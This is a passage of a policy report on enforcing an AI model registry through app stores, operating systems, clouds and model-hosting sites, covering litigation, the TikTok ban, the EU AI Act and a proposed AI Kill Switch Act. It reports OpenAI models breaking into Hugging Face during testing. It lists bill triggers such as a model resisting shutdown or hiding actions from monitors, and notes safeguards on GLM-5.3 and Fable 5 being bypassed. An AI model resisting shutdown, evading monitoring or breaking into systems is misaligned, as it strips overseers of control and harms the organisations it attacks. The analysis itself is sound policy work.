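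These orders decide only whether Texas may enforce the law during the appeal, not whether it is constitutional. The technology policy think tank ITIF complained in its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) that Texas had "deputized private app-store operators" as gatekeepers to protected speech. An AI registry would face the same complaint.

The appeals court's reasoning would help a government that wanted app stores to refuse unregistered AI apps, since those apps are also sold or offered through store listings. It applies less well to a check by the operating system. A student who loads a free model onto a laptop is not buying anything from a store, and a court might see a ban on running the model as closer to a ban on reading a file. The judges also stressed the state's interest in protecting children, which would not support a rule that applied equally to adults.

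### Who should have the duty

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined how to divide these duties. Winecoff and Cooper (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, make five recommendations for laws meant to give young people safer default settings:

- App developers should be responsible for meeting the safety rules.
- If another company must help, it should be the maker of the operating system and not the app store.
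- The operating system should only supply an age signal, with strong privacy protection, to apps that request it.
- The duty should cover phones and other mobile devices, not desktop computers.
- Rules for app stores should not favour companies that own both the store and the operating system.

They compare an app developer to a restaurant, which is responsible for the safety of its food even though it depends on farmers and distributors. A developer can switch off a risky feature for children and leave the rest of the app alone, but an operating system or store can only allow or block the whole app. The same limit applies to an AI app in which one feature uses an unregistered model.

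Winecoff and Cooper argue for leaving out desktops because making them as resistant to evasion as phones would probably require significant restrictions on what software people can run, and might be impossible on many existing machines. This argument applies even more strongly to AI models.

But their brief is about making most children's experience somewhat safer. Responsible developers and a helpful signal would not be enough for a government that wanted to keep a model that could help with biological weapons off every computer, because the person it most needed to stop would be both the developer and the user.

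### Free systems made by volunteers

AB 1043 originally applied to anyone who developed, licensed or controlled an operating system. That clearly included Apple and Microsoft, and it also seemed to include the companies and volunteers who assemble and give away the many versions of Linux, called distributions.

It was unclear who would be liable. Educated Guesswork asks whether someone who contributes code to Debian, a large volunteer-made distribution, would be personally responsible for its age signal. A law could place the duty on the nonprofit that supports Debian or the company behind Ubuntu, but Linux Mint has no such obvious candidate. Under the original act, a project could have faced a $500,000 penalty for negligence if 200 children used its system, even if it had earned nothing from the software.

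In response, MidnightBSD, a small free operating system related to Unix, and DB48X, which is calculator software, changed their terms to forbid use in California. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, said it was taking legal advice and had no firm plans. Some Linux developers discussed a common way for distributions to answer apps' requests for a user's age bracket, but others saw this as giving in too early.

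After the complaints, Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who had written AB 1043, introduced an amendment, AB 1856, in February 2026. It passed the state senate by 39 votes to 0 and the assembly by 69 to 0, according to CyberInsider (2026), and Newsom signed it on 10 September. The amendment exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it.

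An earlier version of the amendment would also have extended the age signal to browsers and websites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized that extension in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026). Lawmakers removed it, and in July EFF dropped its opposition to the amendment, though it still objects to AB 1043 itself.

EFF pointed out that it is unclear whether the exemption covers commercial products built on free software. Android is the largest example, since most phones combine its open-source core with closed software from Google.

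ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) observes that age signals on devices depend on an identifiable, accountable operator. California exempted systems that lack one. This does little to weaken the age-signal requirement. Winecoff and Cooper cite surveys in which 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, and very few of those phones run a volunteer-made system.

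The same exemption would make a check on AI models ineffective, because Linux runs on most of the servers that host AI and is popular with people who run open-weight models at home. A rule limited to commercial systems would cover the laptops of people who mostly use chatbots hosted elsewhere, but miss most of the machines that run the models.

Removing the exemption would not solve the problem either. Canonical could add a model check to Ubuntu, but its users have the source code and the right to change it. One of them could remove the check and publish the modified version within hours, and an authority would then have to find that person, who might live abroad.

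To stop people from using the altered version, computers would have to refuse any operating system without an approved signature, with no way for the owner to switch off secure boot. Volunteers could still read and edit the code, but they could not run their changes without permission. Some free software could not lawfully come with such a computer. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which covers many of the basic tools in Linux distributions, generally requires a company that sells consumer devices with that software to give buyers any keys they need to install a modified version.

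## Orders to remove an AI system, errors and appeals

Any app store can take down an app that an official has named, although no operating system can recognise every unregistered model. The difficulty lies in the order itself, because a law has to settle who may give it and on what grounds, how fast the platform must act, and how the provider gets its product back if the official was wrong. The largest American test so far involved the video app TikTok.

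### The TikTok law

In August 2020, President Trump issued an executive order to ban dealings with ByteDance, TikTok's ultimate owner, which had operations in China. Federal courts blocked the resulting bans before they took effect because they exceeded his emergency powers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). An official who wants to order an app's removal therefore needs a statute that clearly allows it.

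In April 2024 Congress passed a law that forbids app stores and internet hosting companies from helping to distribute, maintain or update an app that a foreign adversary controls. The law names TikTok and ByteDance, and the president can designate other foreign-controlled apps with more than a million monthly users if he finds they significantly threaten national security. It covers apps on which people create, share and view content, so it might not apply to a chatbot whose answers only one user sees. The ban begins 270 days after designation, which for TikTok meant 19 January 2025. The owner can avoid it by selling the app to someone the adversary doesn't control.

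If an app store or host violates the law, the attorney general can sue it for up to $5,000 for each American who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). For all 170 million of TikTok's American users, the maximum would be $850 billion, about twice Apple's annual revenue.

The Supreme Court heard TikTok's challenge on 10 January 2025 and rejected it 9–0 a week later, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They considered the law *content neutral* because it dealt with who controlled TikTok and what data the app collected, regardless of what its users said. Such a law has to pass only *intermediate scrutiny*, which means it must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially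 more speech than necessary. The justices held that the law met this test as a way to keep China from collecting the data of tens of millions of Americans.

The government had also argued that China could secretly alter what TikTok's users saw. Justifying the law that way comes closer to regulating content, and the Court avoided relying on the argument by concluding that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but had "serious reservations" about calling the law content neutral. The Court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding. The ruling would help a government defend a ban on a foreign-controlled AI app that collects a lot of personal data, but it would be much less help in defending an order against an American developer.

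### A year without enforcement

TikTok cut off its American users on the evening of 18 January. Apple and Google removed it from their stores, along with ByteDance's other apps. Marvel Snap, a card game from a Californian studio, went offline too because a ByteDance subsidiary published it.

The next day TikTok came back online, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to punish the companies that kept it running. On 20 January he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law lets a president delay the ban once, by up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that a sale is making significant progress. Trump's order did not cite that provision or report any progress. He renewed the pause several times, so the ban was legally in force but not enforced for just over a year, until a joint venture took over TikTok's American operations on 22 January 2026.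 ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, and Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data, was one of the three largest investors.

The hosts and the stores reacted differently to the same promise. TikTok's hosts resumed service within hours, before Trump took office. Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be liable. They had reason to be careful, because the government had told the Supreme Court that it could sue up to five years after a violation, so a later administration could have sued them. A host that dropped TikTok would also have lost a huge customer, while Apple and Google lose little from one missing app.

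An order of this kind depends on the president's willingness to enforce it. The Senate had passed the law by 79 votes to 18 and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously, but Trump could still suspend it because only the attorney general could sue the platforms. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts generally give the executive wide discretion not to prosecute, and would review the pause only if someone injured by it sued. A president could use the same discretion to spare one AI developer and threaten another. Congress could also let state attorneys general or private parties enforce an AI registry, but platforms would then face more lawsuits and might reject more lawful systems to avoid them.

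### Powers over AI models that already exist

The European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now demand documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

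These powers apply to the model's provider, not to the cloud or app store that carries the model. Under the EU's general product-safety rules, however, national authorities can require online services to restrict access to an AI product if it poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Such an order could bind an app store or a host, but only for a product that an authority has already found dangerous, and it does not oblige anyone to look up registrations.

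The US government has also blocked AI models without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. An app store would have the same difficulty with an order covering only some of its users, and would probably also block more people than required.

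### The House kill-switch bill

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that operate the largest models to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after one of the following incidents:

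- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is so broad that, read literally, it might include a coding assistant that deletes files without being asked. The bill limits the department mainly by requiring that its response be proportionate.

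A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers models developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that sum buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold in FLOP will rise unless officials change it. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If only revenue from the particular model counts, a new model would be exempt until the year after its annual revenue first reached that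 level, though the department could rewrite the definitions.

The AI Kill Switch Act could cover a cloud provider that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. The bill would not cover a provider that only rents out chips or an app store that only lists an app. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at Reed Smith reads the bill as targeting the developers of the most advanced models and the companies that first build systems on them.

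The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test with an unreleased model. The department could argue that an attack on a real company no longer counts as a test, since the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. At the end of November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

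### The Senate draft

Senators have discussed a bill that would let the government block certain AI models before release if it judged them unsafe, according to Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

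Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In a dispute over the Commerce Department's role, Anthropic objected to giving the department a continuing power to obtain injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl. A model would stay available during a court case if officials had to persuade a judge before blocking it, but not if the developer had to sue to lift the block. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that the committee could not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

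| Measure | Who decides | Who must act | Provider's remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law | Congress for TikTok, the president for other apps | App stores and hosts | Sell the app or go to court | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The model's provider | Respond first, then go to court | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Companies that operate and sell large models | Petition, then an appeals court | In committee in late November 2026 |
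| Senate draft | Federal government, details undecided | Developers | Federal court | No agreement by late September 2026 |

Of these four, only the TikTok law directly binds app stores and hosts, and it specifies which apps they must refuse. Lawmakers have considered involving cloud providers. A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI safety office and established oversight of advanced models, chips and infrastructure as a service, but it did not become law.

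### What a wrong flag costs

A store that has to find unregistered apps by itself will make mistakes. Suppose it offers 100,000 AI apps, 200 of which lack a required registration. An automatic check catches 95% of those 200 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It finds 190 unregistered apps, misses ten and flags 1,996 lawful ones. If the store removes every flagged app, it takes down more than ten lawful apps for each unregistered one.

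Advance notice would prevent much of this harm. Suppose a wrongly removed app takes two weeks to return. The 1,996 lawful apps would then be unavailable for about 28,000 days in total. If the store instead gave each developer a week to respond before removal, and that was long enough to correct the mistakes, no lawful app would be removed. The 190 unregistered apps would stay available for another week, or 1,330 days in total. Immediate removal is therefore better only if keeping an unregistered app available for a day does more than about 21 times as much harm as removing a lawful one for a day.

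An app that helps people attack power stations could easily do serious harm, while a recipe assistant whose developer forgot to file a registration form does far less. It would make sense to send the developer a notice when a registration is missing, and to remove an app immediately only if there is evidence that it is dangerous.

Human review also takes fairly little staff time at this scale. If an employee spends half an hour on each of the 2,186 flagged apps, the work takes about 1,090 hours, or just under three weeks for a team of ten. If the reviewers are right 95% of the time, the store still refuses about 100 lawful apps and finds about 180 of the unregistered ones. Review misses a few more offenders but spares almost 1,900 lawful developers.

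American copyright law, which doesn't require such review, gives websites a reason to remove too much. Under a 1998 law, a website that hosts other people's material can avoid liability for their infringements if it promptly removes whatever a copyright owner complains about. The person who posted the material can object, and the host then restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A host may have to pay damages if it leaves infringing material up, but it risks very little by removing too much.

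Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. They reported in 2016 that about 4% of the requests were for material that clearly did not match the work in question. Another 28% or so were clearly questionable, for example because the use might have been lawful. In a Dutch experiment in 2004, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a 19th-century text, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then complained about it under a false name. Seven providers took it down.

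A registry check should produce fewer errors than copyright complaints, because the store can look up a number instead of taking an interested party's word. Large fines would still push the store towards removing doubtful apps.

Orders to infrastructure companies can cause damage far beyond their targets. In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law requiring internet providers to block sites with child abuse images. The providers often did this by blocking internet addresses that many sites shared. To block fewer than 400 sites, they cut off more than a million innocent ones. A federal judge struck down the law in 2004. A cloud provider that suspends a customer's whole account over one unregistered model would cause similar damage on a smaller scale.

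### Who hears the appeal

Appeals cannot make up for an inaccurate check, because few people use them. In the first half of 2021, YouTube's automatic copyright system made over 700 million claims against videos. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims and won about 60% of those disputes. Most of the undisputed claims were probably right, but some uploaders may not have known how to object or may have feared losing their accounts. If only one in ten of the 1,996 wrongly refused developers appealed, and every appeal succeeded, nearly 1,800 lawful apps would still be refused.

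The EU gives app developers fairly good protection against a store's own mistakes. Under its Digital Services Act, a large store must explain why it removed an app and let the developer complain for free for at least six months. It may not let software alone decide the complaint. The developer can then go to an independent body, which normally has 90 days to decide, though its decision does not bind the store. Ninety days without customers could ruin the company behind the study assistant, so a registry would need a faster procedure for simple mistakes.

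Developers would also need two places to complain, because a store can correct only its own mistakes. If the store confuses the study assistant with another app, it can correct this in an hour. If the authority has wrongly struck the assistant off the registry, the developer has to appeal to the authority or a court. A notice that names the registry entry and whoever made the decision would show the developer where to complain.

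Fast proceedings can also hurt the developer. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice*, notes that the TikTok law left less time than normal for court review. ByteDance could afford lawyers who worked through the holidays. A small AI company might need more time to challenge a complicated technical finding, so a short deadline for the authority should not mean an equally short one for the developer.

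### Code, speech and prior restraint

In the United States, a developer could object that an order to refuse its software violates the First Amendment. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish some encryption software abroad. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in Bernstein v. Department of Justice that the software's source code was speech and that the licence was a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which judges view with particular suspicion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, but another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. An official who can keep a model out of every app store and cloud has a power over code similar to that of the officials who granted those licences.

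The government would reply that it may regulate what software does, even if the software is also speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted this argument when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court treated the program as speech but found that the ban was aimed at what the program did. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, while nobody can read billions of learned numbers that way.

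Developers can answer that researchers study and exchange weights, and that users have a right to receive the text a model produces. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death. Her ruling does not bind other courts.

Much would depend on how the registry worked. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to decide quickly, take the matter to a judge themselves and prove their case. The kill-switch bill would fail that test, since the model stays off and the company has to go to court. Its supporters could argue that the test does not apply, because the bill responds to an accident rather than a message. In 2002 the Court ruled that a content-neutral permit system for events in Chicago's parks did not have to meet the test, provided that officials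 followed clear standards and courts could review their decisions.

A registry would resemble the park permits if it accepted every complete application, but it would be much more like film censorship if officials could withhold registration until they liked a chatbot's answers, as officials in China apparently can.

Officials who tried to avoid these questions by privately asking a store to drop an app would take a greater legal risk than if they issued a formal order. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in National Rifle Association v. Vullo, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An informal request also leaves the developer with no decision to appeal.

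App stores and hosts may have free-speech rights of their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that they were not parties to the TikTok case, so a store could still have argued that punishing it for listing the app violated the First Amendment. No court considered that argument while the TikTok ban lasted, because the attorney general never sued Apple, Google or TikTok's hosts.

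## AI systems these checks do not reach

Even a lawful and well-aimed order to an app store or cloud provider has no effect on a model that neither carries. People can also use AI through a website, on a cloud in another country, in a data centre that the developer owns, or on their own computers. Nobody has counted all this activity. The available figures suggest that only a small share of it is beyond everyone's control, but that share involves copies of some very capable models.

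### Websites, foreign clouds and private data centres

A service that people open in a browser avoids only the app store's checks. If a study company offers a maths assistant on a website, the model still runs on a cloud provider's chips, and the provider could suspend it. The checks reach less when the provider is abroad.

The share of AI computing power that lies abroad depends on which country is regulating. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, with roughly 18% spread across all other countries. An American registry enforced by data centres in the United States would therefore cover most of the hardware. A regulator in Brazil or Germany would depend largely on American cloud companies, which would comply if they had enough local business to lose.

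A developer with its own data centres, such as Google or Meta, does not need a cloud provider that could refuse it service. Such companies are easy to find, because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, and they have offices and revenue that a court can reach. The regulator can give orders to the developer directly, but it has no independent provider to confirm what the developer is running.

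A privately owned computer is harder to supervise, because once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run them without any other company's involvement. Such use probably makes up a small share of AI use by volume. If a million people each ran a model at home for an hour a day at 25 tokens a second, they would produce 90 billion tokens a day. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day, so the home users would add about 0.2% to that. The comparison is rough, since Google's figure includes text that its models read as well as text they write. Volume is also a poor guide to danger, because an attacker needs only one copy of a model.

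### How much memory a model needs

What people can run at home depends mostly on memory. A computer has to keep the weights in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed, and the space they take up is easy to calculate:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 70 × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits it needs 140. Compressing a model to 4 bits usually makes it slightly less accurate. The conversation also takes up memory, and a long document can add several gigabytes.

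| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | What could hold it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| A medium-sized model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A laptop with 64 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | about 200 GB | A very expensive desktop |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | At least 7 H100s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | At least 18 H100s |

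Nvidia's best gaming card of 2025, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for the 70-billion-parameter model. Apple launched a desktop computer that year with up to 512 gigabytes. That version cost about $9,500 and could hold Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model in mid-2024.

The strongest open-weight model today is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the machine has to hold them all because different tokens use different parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it. Running it on 18 H100s would require about $610,000 of chips, at the $34,000 average price of Megaspeed's chips. That rules out hobbyists but not universities,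 medium-sized companies or well-funded criminals. The 18 chips also have only about 2% of the computing power at which section 744.24 of the export rules begins to apply.

New capabilities tend to reach organisations with a few servers first, and people with a good gaming computer some months later, as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

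### Chinese models inside American companies

Many organisations with servers already run open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. They found the models "already widely used across the American economy" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), although much of that use is hard to track.

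Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another version summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Smalley explains in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt.

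These figures don't show what share of American companies use Chinese models. The committees examined three companies in detail, and their chairs wanted to warn against the practice. Spending data would not show this share either, because Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing.

Each of the three companies has American offices and could receive an order directly, and Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States. The difficulty is knowing which model a product uses. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. A registry of products could have listed Composer 2 without mentioning Moonshot.

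The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product. This would help a buyer or cloud provider whose suppliers are honest, but a supplier could leave a model off the list as easily as Anysphere left one out of its marketing. Sudden bans would also be disruptive in some cases. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

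### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

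The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it was 64 days behind. The 64 days should matter more to a regulator than the 93, because for those 64 days people could get this level of performance only from closed models. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so their lead could be longer.

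Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in its latest general estimate, from May 2026. Its estimate the previous October had been about three months. Other measures give different answers:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases that figure on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.
- The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
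- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones.
- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

Private tests are probably a better guide than public ones, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. Predictions have been less reliable than measurements. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted a frontier release on that date, but on that day Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind.

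### What a few months are worth

Platforms can withhold a dangerous capability only while closed models are its sole source. Suppose officials need 45 days after a closed model's release to establish that it is dangerous and order clouds and app stores to restrict it. If an equally capable open-weight model appears 120 days after that release, the order limits access to the capability for 75 days, and if it appears after 64 days, for 19. The platforms would still have to obey the order afterwards, but anyone determined to get the capability could download the open-weight model.

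In April 2026, without a government order, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

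Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but other testers also found the model highly capable. A US government centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users. The five months therefore helped defenders only where they had repaired the flaws and delivered the repairs.

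Open-weight models can also become more dangerous while the gap stays the same. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do and not just by how far behind they are. If a capability becomes dangerous at a certain level, the gap only determines when open-weight models reach that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap on cyber tasks has broadly held since July while open-weight models have improved.

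A registry could shorten the lead that closed American models have over foreign open-weight models. If registration delayed the American models by two months while foreign developers carried on as before, a four-month lead would shrink to two. The effect would be smaller if those developers depend on the closed models, because the delay would slow them too. The House chairs cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. Where that is true, stricter checks on who opens an account might protect the lead better than a registry.

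### Sites that host models

People usually download open weights from a site such as Hugging Face, which could also enforce the rules. Moonshot uploaded the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, there in July 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Unlike an app store, a hosting site holds the model itself, so it can compute the hash, verify the developer's signature and look for a registry entry before it publishes the model.

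Hugging Face also hosts a very large number of models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models there in March 2026. Spending half an hour reviewing each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. The site could check hashes automatically and reserve human review for the largest models, whose size it can read from the files, but this would miss a small model trained for a dangerous purpose.

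Hugging Face would have to check a model before publishing its weights, because it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A developer it turned away could still publish the weights on its own website or on a site in its own country. The model would then be harder to find, which might deter casual users but would do little to stop a capable attacker.

Restrictions would also deprive lawful users of benefits. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to special tasks and rely on them not to change. Some safety research requires the weights. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because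 attackers adapt faster than a hospital can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue's company depends on open models, but his example is real.

It is best to intervene before a developer releases the weights, and for the strongest open-weight models the decision to release is made largely in China. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions could limit the models' spread more than any duty on an American hosting site.

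### Is compute still a usable point of control?

Some critics think capable open-weight models have undermined the idea of governing AI through computing power. Ansari cites Alexander, who considers this approach partly obsolete because people no longer have to run models on a few clouds. Ansari also cites Gomes, who argues that restricting access to open weights without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

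Estimates of training compute also support the critics. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Its estimates for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a registry with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have required an entry for any of these models.

Defenders of compute-based checks can use the same figures. To perform 5.8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 1,900 H100s. That is two and a half times the number at which section 744.24 begins to apply, and too many to keep in a home. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for regulating compute because officials can measure it and every frontier model needs it. To account for better algorithms, it proposes lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches an established level of performance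 with less compute.

Scher writes that the small clusters on which researchers develop many new training methods are practically impossible to detect. But Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

Serving the public takes a lot of hardware too. A laptop that produces 25 tokens a second makes about 2.2 million in a day. If a million students each used 10,000 tokens a day, the study company would need more than 4,600 such laptops running nonstop. In practice it would rent chips from a cloud provider, which could cut off its access.

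The defenders are therefore right about the risks of training a more capable model than any before it, such as the risk that its developer can't control it. They are also right about products that do harm because millions of people use them, such as a companion chatbot that is bad for children. Training such a model and running such a chatbot both require large data centres, and the chatbot also needs customers who can find it.

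The critics are right about harm that one person or a small group can do with a model that already exists. Someone who makes fake nude images of a classmate needs only a small model and a home computer. The House chairs cite reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A government has to act against such people before the weights are public or strengthen potential victims' defenses, for example by getting software fixes to users faster.

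A group that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once for a large-scale attack might have to rent enough chips to attract a cloud provider's attention. But an attacker with one target would spend too little for the provider to notice, at about $1,000 for each Firefox version.

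## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

To notice an attacker who rents only a few chips, a cloud provider would have to monitor all its small customers, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong. Checks by app stores and operating systems would also require someone to keep records about lawful users.

### What each check would collect

| Check | What it would record | Who would hold the record |
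|---|---|---|
| Identity check at the cloud | Owners' names, home addresses, nationalities and payment details | The cloud provider and its resellers |
| Workload check | Hours of use, chip activity and network traffic | The cloud provider, perhaps also a regulator |
| App check | Which apps a person installs, and when | The app store or operating-system maker |
| Model check on a home computer | Which models a person opens, and when | The operating-system maker or the registry |

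The model check could be the most intrusive. People often run a model at home because they don't want anyone else to see their questions. A registry lookup would not reveal the questions, but the model's name could reveal their subject. For example, if someone opens a model fine-tuned on asylum law every night, the lookups would disclose a good deal about their life.

One risk of keeping such records is a breach. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor. Users had sent them in to appeal decisions about their age. A cloud provider's identity files would be a similar target.

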